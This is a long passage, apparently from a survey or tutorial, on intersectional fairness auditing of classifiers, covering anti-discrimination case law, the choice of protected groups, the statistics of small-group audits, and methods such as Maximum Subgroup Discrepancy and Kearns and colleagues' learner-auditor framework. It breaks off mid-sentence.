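Protecting only single attributes is much simpler, but correcting an overall gap can do harm within a smaller group. In Alabdulmohsin's experiment on the Adult income data, correcting the overall sex gap widened the gap among American Indians. This happened with a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees), a method that looks at the ten most similar people, and a neural network.

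This can happen because the adjustment uses one cut-off for women and another for men, whatever their race. Suppose women trail men by 20 percentage points in a large racial group and by 5 points in a small one. New cut-offs that raise women's rates by 20 points relative to men's in both groups would close the gap in the large group but put men 15 points behind in the small one. Requiring parity within each racial group avoids this because each group gets its own pair of cut-offs.

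The experiment measured the size of the covariance between decisions and sex but not its sign, so it doesn't show whether American Indian women or men were disadvantaged. American Indians are only about 1% of the 48,842 people in the dataset, and the fifth of the data set aside for testing would contain fewer than 100 of them. Chance could account for some of the increase, and the agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems because they all used the same data. Still, an employer that had checked only the overall gap between women and men would have reported an improvement.

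### What the law lists

The usual starting point is a statute's list of protected attributes. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For lenders, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 adds marital status, age and income from public assistance. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine characteristics.

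These lists are closed, so a court can't add an entry, although it can reinterpret one. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has an open list. It prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's rights on any ground "such as" sex, race, language or religion, and the list ends with "other status".

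With a closed list, a lender knows in advance which attributes to check, and a legislature has approved them. But the list can omit a group for decades, as happened with sexual orientation. An open list can protect people nobody had thought of when it was written, but no organisation can turn "other status" into a definite class of groups and certify that it has checked them all.

The law also limits how an organisation may close a gap. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. An American employer can therefore compare acceptance rates across any number of groups, but it may not be able to use the separate cut-offs that Alabdulmohsin used.

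### Combined claims in court

A list of attributes doesn't settle whether the law protects their combinations. In the best-known case, five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis plant. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant had employed only one Black woman before 1970, a janitor. By late 1973, 155 of its about 8,500 workers were Black women, who made up nearly 22% of the metropolitan area's population. In January 1974 the company laid off a quarter of its workforce, starting with the newest employees, and every Black woman except the janitor lost her job.

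In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, had ruled against the women. It held that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The judge said that combining the claims would create a "super-remedy", and feared new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". He rejected the sex claim partly because General Motors had hired women for years before 1964, but none of the women in production before 1970 was Black.

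The judge made the same mistake as an auditor who checks sex and race separately. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) used the case to introduce the idea of intersectionality. She argued that courts protected Black women only to the extent that their experience matched that of white women or Black men.

On appeal, the judges wrote that they did "not subscribe entirely" to this reasoning. They upheld part of the decision on other grounds, because of two new Supreme Court rulings, and sent part of it back to the lower court. Three years later another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, went further in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). According to *The Race Plus Sex Theory of Discrimination*, the court ruled that discrimination against Black women can exist even if an employer doesn't discriminate against Black men or white women.

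More recently, a group of older women sued a casino company that had laid them off. In *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit let them pursue a claim under Title VII that the layoffs disproportionately affected women over 40, although that statute doesn't cover age. Shawe Rosenthal's *Title VII Covers Intersectional “Sex-Plus-Age” Claims* reports that the Tenth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to accept such a claim, and that no statute needs to protect the second trait. JD Supra's account of the case gives the example of an employer that fires Yankees fans, which discriminates by sex if it fires only the female fans but not if it fires all of them.

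In the theorem's terms, the sensitive attribute S must be on the list of protected attributes, but the group G in which we compare women with men can be almost any group. No useful classifier can guarantee fairness between women and men in every G at once. Courts don't require that, because plaintiffs have to challenge a particular practice and the employer can defend it as a business necessity.

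European law has been slower to recognise discrimination based on a combination of traits. In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), a pension scheme paid survivors' benefits only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris, the claimant, was already past that age when Ireland first recognised same-sex partnerships. The EU's Court of Justice rejected his claim, reasoning that a rule that did not discriminate by age or sexual orientation alone could not discriminate by the two combined. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) cites the case as a clear example of intersectional discrimination.

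The UK's *Equality Bill* of 2009 included a clause on combined discrimination, but only for two characteristics at a time. Parliament passed the bill in 2010, but governments did not bring that clause into force. Labour's manifesto promised stronger protection against "dual discrimination", but the government had not formally introduced the legislation by 12 May 2026, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a new Race Equality Act?* (2026). New York City's hiring-audit rule already requires figures for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

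### Where to stop

Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, raises a modern version of the St. Louis judge's worry about permutations. Kong argues that defining fairness as parity among combinations of attributes creates a dilemma. Protecting every combination means splitting groups until only individuals remain. Thirty yes-or-no attributes already give more than a billion combinations. Stopping sooner means picking some attributes over others, which Kong regards as another form of fairness gerrymandering.

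Kong imagines a company whose hiring algorithm has learned from 25 years of records. Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities did well there, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees did badly, so the algorithm favors the first group. The company could protect the second group or treat its poor record as a coincidence, but it can't tell from the records which to do.

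Kong considers the two usual rules for limiting which groups to protect inadequate. Protecting only the attributes named in a statute excludes people the law does not yet recognise, and protecting only groups with plenty of data excludes people who are rare in the data because of the discrimination they face.

Both criticisms are fair, but they don't make every stopping point arbitrary. Any usable list has to leave some groups out, so an omission alone isn't a decisive objection. A critic can make a better objection by naming an omitted group and giving a reason to include it. For example, there was a good reason to look at Black women at General Motors, because the company had hired almost none of them. It is harder to think of a reason to look at Asian men with West Coast degrees, unless something about the company explains their record.

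Philosophers disagree about what counts as a good reason to protect a group. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines discrimination as applying only to socially salient groups, meaning groups whose perceived membership affects how people interact in many different settings. This includes groups defined by race or sex but excludes the group constructed in the impossibility proof, since nobody treats "had a career break and passed, or had no break and failed" as a kind of person. One argument for this restriction is that employers, landlords and lenders may all treat a salient group the same way, so the harm adds up. However, a classifier can also disadvantage people for a trait that nobody notices, such as the browser they use to apply.

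Kong adopts Iris Marion Young's account, which starts from structural oppression, meaning the deep injustices that some groups suffer through ordinary habits, stereotypes and institutional rules, even when everyone means well. On this view, the company in Kong's example should look for the process that held some employees back. If managers tend to promote graduates of their own universities, that might deserve correction, but it would not by itself put West Coast graduates in the same position as Asian women, whom the company hardly ever promoted.

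A history of exclusion is easier to document. Wu and colleagues want organisations to justify their adjustments by the problem's history. They suggest that a Southern college that discriminated against Black students until the 1970s should use a different admissions model from a historically Black college. Outsiders can check this kind of justification, but relying on history favours groups with a recorded history of exclusion and can miss new forms of discrimination.

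All three accounts limit which traits count, unlike Cangiotti and Loi's argument, which treats every trait other than desert as arbitrary. The three accounts work best as separate grounds for adding an attribute to the statutory list, because each covers cases that the others miss.

### Crossing categories and explaining disadvantage

*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) describes intersectionality as the theory that overlapping systems of oppression harm people who belong to several protected categories, and infers that fairness should hold at the intersections of protected attributes. Kong objects that this drops the most important part of the theory. Racism and sexism work together to harm Black women, and a finer table of categories doesn't explain how. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) reviews papers on AI fairness and similarly objects that many reduce intersectionality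 to fairness between subgroups, including some that begin by discussing power in depth.

Kong's main example is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's tests of commercial face recognition systems. Error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for Black women and at most 0.3% for white men. The training images were mostly of white people and men. Kong traces this imbalance to the assumptions of the workers who collected the images, to the poor pay and insecurity that gave those workers little say, and to technology companies that employed few Black women. Dividing the users into even smaller groups would not reveal these causes.

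A parity requirement wouldn't necessarily fix it either, since a company could equalise the error rates by making the system worse for white men. But only a comparison of the four combinations exposed the size of the problem. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* accepts that such comparisons are useful when they lead people to investigate the causes. The objection is therefore strongest against an organisation that closes the gap in its figures and then stops investigating.

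Kanubala and Valera try to build part of the theory into the measurements. They separate disadvantages that simply add up from those that arise only in combination, using the quantity

P(Black women) − P(white women) − P(Black men) + P(white men)

where each P is an acceptance rate. Suppose the rates are 40%, 50%, 50% and 60%. The result is zero, because being Black and being a woman each cost 10 points and Black women bear both costs. In the gerrymandered example that accepted only Black men and white women, the result is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, the lowest possible value, although neither race nor sex makes any difference by itself.

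In tests on simulated loan decisions, existing measures of intersectional fairness, including Kearns and colleagues', were more sensitive to disadvantages that add up than to those that arise only in combination. Checking race and sex separately would find the first kind but miss the second, so the difference matters to an organisation deciding which combinations to include. It matters less once parity has to hold in every combination, since both kinds violate that requirement. The quantity gives no information about causes, so it addresses only part of Kong's objection.

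Kong also argues that equal rates can be unfair even when the right groups are compared. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a field in which very few Black women hold doctorates. Admitting a third of each group would admit 10 white men and 1 Black woman, which preserves the imbalance. Kong would admit Black women at a higher rate. This objection concerns parity as a measure rather than the choice of groups. American universities would find it hard to act on because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

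A harder problem for any list is that the records may lack the category that matters. Kong recounts how airport body scanners treat Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary. The operator must select "male" or "female", and the scanner flags Costanza-Chock's body as suspicious either way. Nobody can compare false alarm rates for nonbinary passengers if the system records only two sexes. Buyl and De Bie add that disability covers very different conditions, and that people may report their ethnicity differently depending on the time and place. An organisation therefore needs to examine the options on its forms before combining them.

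## Working out how many groups the data can support

An employer may have a good reason to include every group on its list and still have too few applicants to check them all. An auditor sees only a sample of decisions, and in any sample some groups do badly by chance. The larger and more varied the set of groups, the easier it is to find one that did badly by chance.

### Why an unrestricted search always finds a gap

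Suppose an employer decides on 2,000 applicants by tossing a fair coin for each. Everyone has the same chance, so the procedure favours no group. But if an auditor can count any set of applicants as a group, the auditor can combine the accepted women with the rejected men, as in the impossibility proof. Within that group, the acceptance rates for women and men differ by 100 percentage points.

The same trick works on any sample that contains an accepted woman and a rejected man. An auditor who is allowed to use any subset will therefore report a 100-point gap whether or not the rule is fair, so the report is not evidence of bias.

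Unlike the group in that proof, which is defined by features, the coin-toss group is only a list of names. Describing it by birth date and postcode wouldn't help, because next year's coin tosses would be unrelated to either. Kearns and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier auditing method, saying that its search over all possible subgroups creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting.

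### VC dimension

The VC dimension measures how close a class of groups comes to containing every subset. It is the size of the largest set of people that the class can split in every possible way.

The class of groups "everyone above a certain age" has a VC dimension of 1. With one applicant aged 30, a cut-off of 20 includes her and a cut-off of 40 leaves her out. With two applicants aged 30 and 50, a cut-off can pick out both, neither or only the older one, but never only the younger one.

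Age ranges, such as "between 25 and 40", can pick out any subset of two applicants aged 30 and 50. If a third applicant is 40, no range includes the other two without including her. The same is true of the middle person in any group of three, so the VC dimension of age ranges is 2.

If 2,000 applicants all have different birth dates, age ranges can pick out 2,001,001 different subsets of them, while the total number of possible subsets has 603 digits.

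A class can contain infinitely many groups and still have a small VC dimension. For example, the class of groups defined by a weighted sum of 18 attributes and a cut-off has a VC dimension of 19. For a finite list, the VC dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups, because it takes 2ᵏ groups to split k people in every possible way. The 3.5 billion combinations of 20 yes-or-no features therefore have a VC dimension of at most 31. If every set of files counts as a group, the VC dimension is about a million.

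### From VC dimension to sample size

For a single group, the chance that a figure from m people misses the true value by more than ε falls roughly as exp(−2ε²m). A class with VC dimension d can split m people in at most about mᵈ ways. So the chance that the sample misleads the auditor about any group is roughly

mᵈ × exp(−2ε²m)

The second factor wins once m is well above d·log(m)/(2ε²). With every subset allowed, the first factor would be 2ᵐ, and for small ε the product would never become small. (A full proof takes more care, because groups that agree on the sample can differ outside it.)

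Kearns and colleagues prove a version that covers every classifier in a class H and every group in a class 𝒢 at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, their measure of unfairness on the sample differs from its true value by no more than about

√( [(VC(H) + VC(𝒢))·log m + log(1/δ)] / m )

Ignoring logarithms and constants, the sample must have about (VC(H) + VC(𝒢))/ε² people. The two dimensions are added because the proof concerns people who are both accepted and in the group. The number of ways to pick out such people from a sample is at most the number of ways classifiers can split it times the number of ways groups can.

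The term for classifiers matters when someone checks a classifier on the same data that trained it. An auditor with fresh data is checking only one classifier, so VC(𝒢) is enough. Kearns and colleagues used linear classifiers with 122 features, which have a VC dimension of 123, and groups with a VC dimension of 19. For an error of 0.01, the formula gives 1.42 million records for a check on the training data and 190,000 for a check on fresh data.

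Their dataset had 1,994 records, each describing an American community, and they measured unfairness on the records they had trained on, treating these as the whole population. They tried only tolerances below 0.03, while √(142/1,994) is about 0.27. The bound is a worst case, but it does not guarantee that violations would stay this small in other communities.

### What weighting by group size gives up

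These sample sizes apply to Kearns and colleagues' share-weighted measure, which is the absolute value of the covariance between acceptance and membership in the group. For a group with population share a and acceptance rate r_G, and an overall rate r, that covariance is

a·r_G − a·r = a·(r_G − r)

The covariance is an average over the whole sample, so even a class with billions of groups needs only a moderate amount of data. But to recover the gap in acceptance rates, the auditor has to divide the covariance by a, the group's share of the population, which magnifies any error. If the covariance is off by 0.005, the gap is off by 5 percentage points for a group that makes up a tenth of the population and by 50 points for one that makes up a hundredth.

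A tolerance on the covariance has the same effect. With a tolerance of 0.005, the largest permitted gaps are:

| Group's share of the population | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point |
| 10% | 5 points |
| 1% | 50 points |
| 0.5% | 100 points |

An employer that accepts half of all applicants could reject every member of a 1% group and still comply.

Himmelreich and colleagues add that the measure can discourage organisations from collecting data. Suppose a group's rate is 70 points below the overall rate and the tolerance is 0.01. If the group makes up 1% of the records, its score is 0.007 and the rule passes. If the organisation collects more records until the group makes up 20%, the score is 0.14 and the same rule fails. (The paper misprints this score as 0.014, which doesn't affect the argument.) An auditor can remove this incentive by using the group's known share of the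 population instead of its share of the records, but that doesn't help groups that are a small share of the population.

### The arithmetic of small groups

Suppose the employer's 2,000 applicants include a 1% group, which has 20 members, and the rule accepts 10 of them. The usual 95% margin for a rate r among n people is

±1.96 × √( r(1 − r)/n )

which here is ±22 points. The group's long-run acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Getting the margin down to ±5 points takes about 384 members, or a random sample of 38,400 applicants.

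If the question is only what happened to those 20 people, there is no margin, because the employer knows all 20 decisions. The margin matters for a promise about how the rule will treat future applicants.

Comparing women with men inside the group is even harder. With 10 of each and acceptance rates near 50%, the margin of error on the gap between their rates is ±44 percentage points. Reducing it to ±5 points takes about 768 women and 768 men. For equal opportunity, only people who would do the job well count towards these numbers.

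The same formula shows that weighting by share relaxes the standard for small groups more than the noise requires. Among 2,000 applicants, a 10% group has a margin of error of ±7 points and a 1% group ±22, about three times as wide. Weighting by share, as in the table above, allows the smaller group a gap ten times as wide.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, work out when a group is too small for a difference in its rejection rate to be statistically significant. If the rule rejects half of the population, at least nine members of a group of 10 must be rejected to reach significance. If the rule rejects 90%, a group must have at least 35 members, all rejected. This matches a simple calculation, in which a fair rule would reject all 35 with probability 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. So in a selective process, an auditor may be unable to detect even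 the total exclusion of a small group.

They propose testing whether chance could explain the gap, instead of using a fixed tolerance. The test uses a normal approximation for large groups, but switches to a Bayesian calculation if any of four counts (accepted and rejected people, inside and outside the group) is below 30. The Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, an assumption about the rates made before seeing the data. By default, the prior amounts to one imaginary person in each of the four categories. The computer then draws many sets of rates that fit both the prior and the data, calculates the gap for each, and reports a violation if the middle 95% of the gaps excludes zero. The choice of prior matters in a group of 10, because the group's two imaginary members supply a sixth of the evidence. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same combination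 of methods.

Ferrara and colleagues compared the test with a fixed 10-point threshold on COMPAS and Adult, using 20 random splits into training and test sets. For one small COMPAS group, the threshold flagged a violation in roughly half of the splits, while the test never did. For one large Adult group, the threshold missed a small gap that the test detected.

The comparison is a good reason to report margins but a weaker reason to drop the tolerance. Without a tolerance, a gap of 0.2 points between two groups of a million people each would count as a violation, though few people would care about it. A small group may also pass only because it is small.

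Himmelreich and colleagues deal with the second problem by asking who bears the burden of proof. They set a minimum performance that the classifier must reach in every group. The "optimist" calls the classifier fair unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum, and the "pessimist" calls it fair only if the data show that every group is above it. Suppose the minimum is 70% accuracy and a group has 20 members. By their formulas, 11 correct decisions are enough for the optimist, but the pessimist requires 17. Someone who guarantees fairness is in the pessimist's position, but can often make the test easier to pass by collecting more data.

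### Testing many groups at once

These calculations treat one group at a time. An auditor who tests 2,520 fair groups at the 5% level should expect about 126 false alarms.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 2,520 groups, the 1.96 in the margin becomes about 4.27. A margin of ±5 points then requires about 1,820 people per group instead of 384, which is less than five times as many. Filling every cell increases the total sample far more than the correction does. If the cells are equally large, the auditor needs about 4.6 million people in all.

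No test can avoid this entirely. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) prove in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* that with N equally large groups, a reliable test for whether the largest unweighted gap is zero or at least ε needs on the order of N/ε² randomly sampled people. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define about a million cells, so at ε = 0.05 the test needs about 419 million people. Kearns and colleagues can estimate the share-weighted measure for the same cells with only about 20/ε², or 8,000, people. Both figures ignore constant factors, and most of the difference comes from the weighting.

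Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest a compromise that averages the gap over the worst-treated groups, for example those that together hold a quarter of the total weight. For a fixed ε, the data required then grow no faster than the square root of the number of groups. This saves data mainly when there are very many groups, because the bound also has a term that grows as 1/ε⁴. With 2,520 groups and a 5-point gap, that term alone exceeds N/ε². The average can also hide a large gap in a single group. If the 2,520 groups are equal in weight, the worst-treated quarter contains 630 of them, so a 50-point gap in one group and none in the others gives an average of 0.08 points.

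They also show that the amount of data need not depend on the number of groups if the auditor picks groups at random and then samples people from each one picked. Sampling directly from groups is useful for ordinary audits too. If a lender can find 384 members of a group that makes up 1% of its customers, it can study the group without sampling 38,400 customers at random.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) provides margins of error that hold for all groups at once. It uses a bootstrap, which imitates the effect of chance by drawing new samples from the original one, with repeats allowed. For each new sample, the method records the largest change in any group's gap, adjusted for the group's size. The value that 95% of these changes fall below sets the margins. Because the gaps of overlapping groups change together, this method needs less data than Bonferroni.

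The guarantee holds for large samples if the class of groups has a finite VC dimension, so it can cover infinitely many groups, such as those defined by age ranges or weighted sums. In simulations with 100 to 400 people, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held 81% to 87% of the time. Among groups above a chosen size, such as 1% of the sample, a group a quarter as large as another gets a margin twice as wide, but among groups below that size, its margin is 16 times as wide.

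When certifying groups, Cherian and Candès limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, because it can leave people unprotected. When flagging groups, they limit the expected share of flags that are false, because a false flag usually leads only to further investigation. For this they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the groups from smallest p-value to largest and applies a looser standard further down the ranking. A smaller p-value means the group's result would be more surprising if its gap were within the tolerance. With 50 groups and a 10% limit, Bonferroni flags a group only if its p-value is below 0.002, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags at least ten groups if the tenth-smallest p-value is no more than 0.02.

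They applied this to 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, looking for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate more than 5 points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among Black defendants it traced the disparity to the younger ones, which ProPublica's comparison by race alone could not have shown.

For an infinite class of groups, they suggest using half the data to find a few suspicious groups and the other half to test them. The auditor then has to correct only for the number of groups tested, however many the search considered. But each step has only half the data.

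### Pooling groups or leaving them out

An auditor can also estimate a small group's acceptance rate by using data from larger, similar groups, as *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* proposes. Suppose an employer accepts 6 of 20 disabled Black women and 50% of applicants in similar groups. If the auditor counts the similar groups as 20 more people, the estimate is (6 + 10)/40 = 40%. This estimate varies less from sample to sample than the raw rate of 30%, and it is closer to the truth if the groups are alike.

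That assumption is least safe where disadvantages arise only from a combination of attributes. In the gerrymandering example, a model that predicts each group's rate from race and sex separately would predict 50% for Black women, although the rule rejects all of them. With few Black women in the data, the pooled estimate would stay close to 50%. With many attributes, most cells are nearly empty, and Němeček and colleagues note that the result of one such method then depends on the prior and becomes uninformative.

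A size floor avoids guesswork by leaving small groups out. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* trains models to be fair only to groups above a minimum size, arguing that with limited data "there is no hope" of a guarantee for all of them. Its estimation error is of the order of

√( log(number of groups) / size of the smallest group )

Increasing the number of groups from 100 to 10,000 doubles its logarithm and raises the error by about 40%. Adding a group a quarter as large as the current smallest doubles the error. An organisation can therefore include many groups if all of them are large.

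The method also adds every group defined by a single attribute. Without this step, a size floor could remove a whole population. Suppose 2% of applicants have a disability, and race and sex divide them into cells of less than 1%. A 1% floor drops every cell, but the group "applicants with a disability" stays in because it is above the floor. The guarantee still doesn't cover the smaller cells, so it has to state the floor.

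### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

Some measures are designed for large numbers of groups. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares two populations, such as accepted and rejected applicants. For each group defined by a combination of protected attributes, it takes the difference between the group's shares of the two populations. The largest difference is the Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD). In the gerrymandering example, Black women make up none of the accepted applicants and half of the rejected ones, so the MSD is 0.5.

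The amount of data it needs grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. With p yes-or-no attributes there are at most 3ᵖ groups, since a group can require "yes", require "no" or leave the attribute open, and the logarithm of 3ᵖ is less than 2p. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

true MSD ≤ MSD in the sample + 4·√( (2p + log(2/δ)) / (2n) )

where n is the size of the smaller of the two samples. Total variation, a standard distance that adds up the differences over all the cells, can need exponentially more data as attributes are added.

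In tests on American census data with up to 14 protected attributes, the MSD from a small sample was usually close to the MSD from the largest sample, while total variation was still changing as the sample grew. Maximum mean discrepancy, another standard distance, did about as well as MSD, but it doesn't show which group is responsible for the difference.

The guarantee is still loose for an ordinary employer. With 20 attributes and 95% confidence, reducing the last term to 0.05 takes about 142,000 accepted and 142,000 rejected applicants. With 1,000 of each, the term is 0.6, which is larger than the MSD of the gerrymandered rule.

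MSD is also closer to the older measure than its definition suggests. The 2026 paper by Němeček and colleagues proves that

difference in a group's shares = (group's share × gap from the overall rate) / (acceptance rate × rejection rate)

In the gerrymandering example, this is (1/8)/(1/4) = 1/2. The denominator is the same for every group, so the same group is worst treated under both measures, and both give small groups little weight. If an employer accepts half of 2,000 applicants but rejects all 20 members of a group that makes up 1% of the pool, that group's difference is only 0.02.

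*humancompatible.detect* (2025), a Python toolkit that calculates MSD, also lets users check a single named group against a tolerance. An employer worried about that 1% group would do better to check it this way, although a check on 20 members could detect only a very large gap.

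## Auditing and training a classifier over a chosen class of groups

Once an organisation has chosen its groups and has enough data to check them, it has to find the worst-treated group and change the classifier if the gap is too large. It can do this for a handful of groups by calculating each group's acceptance rate and adjusting the cut-offs. If there are millions of groups, a program has to search for the worst-treated one, and training a fair classifier means repeating that search many times.

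### A separate cut-off for each group

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic designed the Randomized Threshold Optimizer for a short list of non-overlapping groups. It uses only each person's score and group, and it changes as few of a trained classifier's decisions as possible while bringing the groups' acceptance rates within a chosen tolerance of each other.

A small example from their paper shows why moving the cut-offs isn't always enough. Here it is with 60 job applicants of three types:

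| Type | Women | Men | Chance of doing well | Best rule under exact parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 15 | 0 | Reject |
| B | 20 | 0 | 1/2 | Accept with probability 7/10 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 1 | Accept |

The employer wants to accept type C and reject type A. For type B, either answer is wrong half the time. Accepting type C gives men an acceptance rate of 10/25 = 40%, so parity requires accepting 14 of the 35 women. Type A women would certainly do badly, so all 14 should come from the 20 women of type B, which makes the probability 14/20 = 7/10. (A probability of 1/2 would give women a rate of only 29%.)

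Parity adds no mistakes here, because the employer still expects 10 among the 60 applicants. A deterministic rule can't achieve parity with so few mistakes. It has to accept all of type B or none, so women's acceptance rate can only be 0%, 43%, 57% or 100%, even if the rule treats women and men of type A differently. Men's can only be 0%, 40%, 60% or 100%. The two rates match only if the employer accepts everyone or rejects everyone, and rejecting everyone makes 20 mistakes. To make only 10 mistakes with a deterministic rule, the employer would have to tolerate a gap of 12/70, or about 17 percentage points, between the two rates.

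The optimizer therefore replaces each group's cut-off with a ramp. If the ramp starts at score b and has width c, then

chance of acceptance = (score − b)/c

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The scores run from −1 to 1, so type B has a score of 0. With a ramp 0.1 wide that starts at −0.07 for women, type B is seven-tenths of the way up.

The program finds the starting points by going through the data one person at a time. With zero tolerance, it moves a group's ramp slightly up whenever a member's chance of acceptance is above a target rate, and slightly down whenever it is below. The ramp settles where the group's average chance of acceptance equals the target. The organisation tries several target rates and keeps the one that works best on separate data.

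If the scores approach the true chances as the data grow, and the ramp narrows slowly enough, the result approaches the most accurate rule that satisfies the tolerance. The guarantee for a finite sample is much weaker. With 100,000 people, two groups and 95% confidence, it only limits the gap on new applicants to about 14 points above the tolerance. This is a worst case, but it is a reason to measure the gap again on new applicants. Small groups need the most care because the program sets each group's ramp using only that group's members.

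Because the method never retrains the model, it also works on one that an organisation has bought and can't change. In Alabdulmohsin and Lucic's tests, it outperformed earlier methods of this kind and did about as well as methods that build fairness into training. To cover combinations of race and sex, an organisation has to list each combination as a separate group. A list of thousands of combinations would leave many groups with too few members to set a ramp. An American employer also may not be allowed to use the cut-offs the method sets for each group.

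### Finding the worst-treated group by predicting decisions

Kearns and colleagues proved that, for larger classes, finding the worst-treated group is essentially the same problem as predicting the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes.

Their gerrymandered classifier accepts only Black men and white women. Suppose an outsider knows the race and sex of the 400 applicants and tries to guess who got in. Guesses based on sex alone are right half the time. But if the outsider guesses "rejected" for Black women and "accepted" for everyone else, the guesses are right for all 100 Black women and for 200 of the other 300 applicants, which is 75% accuracy. This rule also identifies a group that the classifier treats badly, Black women.

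The connection is exact when the classifier accepts half the population. Let a group have population share a and acceptance rate r_G, and guess "accepted" for its members and "rejected" for everyone else. The guess is right for accepted members, whose share of the population is a·r_G. It is also right for non-members who were rejected. Non-members make up 1 − a of the population, and 1/2 − a·r_G of the population are non-members who got in. So

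accuracy = a·r_G + (1 − a) − (1/2 − a·r_G) = 1/2 + 2a·(r_G − 1/2)

The last term is twice the group's score, where the score is the group's share times its gap, the measure that Kearns and colleagues use. If the group has a low acceptance rate, swapping the two guesses reverses the sign. The group that gives the most accurate guess is therefore the one with the highest score. For Black women the score is 1/8, so the accuracy is 1/2 + 2/8, the 75% found above.

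Learning theorists call this prediction problem weak agnostic learning. It is "agnostic" because the class need not contain a rule that predicts the decisions well, and "weak" because the learner only has to beat a coin toss by some margin. Kearns and colleagues proved that an efficient method for auditing gives an efficient method for weak agnostic learning, and vice versa, with some loss in the margin. The result holds for each dataset separately, so a learning method that works well on a particular dataset can also audit the decisions on that dataset.

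If a classifier accepts only 2% of applicants, an auditor who guesses "rejected" for everyone is right 98% of the time but learns nothing. The auditor can fix this by giving each accepted person a weight of 1 − r and each rejected person a weight of −r, where r is the overall acceptance rate. The weights in a group then add up to the number of people in the data times a·(r_G − r), where a is the group's share of those people and r_G is its acceptance rate. The auditor looks for the group whose total is furthest from zero. Ordinary training software can do this if it lets some mistakes count more than others. To audit false positive rates, the auditor runs the same search among people with Y = 0.

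The auditor needs only the protected attributes and the decisions, plus the outcomes for an audit of false positive rates. An outside auditor can therefore search for the worst-treated group without access to the model. Kearns and colleagues note that the auditor may not know which other features the classifier uses, such as consumer data that a credit-scoring company has bought.

### When an audit finds nothing

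Auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which is hard even for simple classes. Kearns and colleagues used this to show that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient algorithm can solve the auditing problem for every dataset, even when groups are defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes or by a weighted sum and a cut-off.

The difficulty is computing time rather than a shortage of data. If a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each of 40 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 12 quintillion possible definitions. A computer checking a billion of them a second would need about 385 years.

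The hardness result is about the worst case, and many learning problems that are hard in the worst case are manageable in practice. But it means that finding a badly treated group is stronger evidence than finding none. If an audit finds such a group, anyone can confirm the result by calculating that group's acceptance rate, ideally on fresh data. If it finds nothing, the classifier may be fair, or the search may have missed a group, since the highest score a search finds is only a lower limit on the highest score in the data.

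Němeček and colleagues show that this matters in practice. They compared the search method of Kearns and colleagues, which relies on linear regression, with mixed-integer optimisation, a slower technique that can prove it has found the best answer. The solver divides the possible groups into batches and calculates an upper limit on the score of any group in each batch. It discards a batch when that limit is below the highest score found so far. Once no batches are left, the highest-scoring group found is the worst-treated group in the class.

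Němeček and colleagues used five sets of Californian census data, with samples of 50,000 people, and treated the recorded outcomes as the decisions to audit. For groups defined by weighted sums, the solver consistently found notably higher unfairness than the older regression method did. They conclude that an auditor using the regression method might certify a classifier as fair when someone else could show that it isn't.

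For combinations of attributes, the solver proved that it had found the worst group. Ten minutes was enough to reach the same scores as the full time limit of nearly three hours. For weighted sums, it ran out of time without a proof, but the remaining ceilings still limit how high a missed group could score. An auditor could report, for example, that the worst group it found scores 0.011 and that no group scores above 0.013. That is far more informative than reporting only that a search found nothing above 0.011.

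The census tests also show why Němeček and colleagues prefer groups defined by combinations. On data about travel time to work, the search over combinations returned "white women", while the search over weighted sums returned a formula with 18 weights, which doesn't make clear who is in the group.

### Training as a game between a learner and an auditor

Finding the worst group doesn't fix the classifier, and correcting that group can harm another. Kearns and colleagues treat training as a game between two programs, called the Learner and the Auditor. The Learner picks a classifier and the Auditor picks a group. For a chosen penalty size C, the result of a round is

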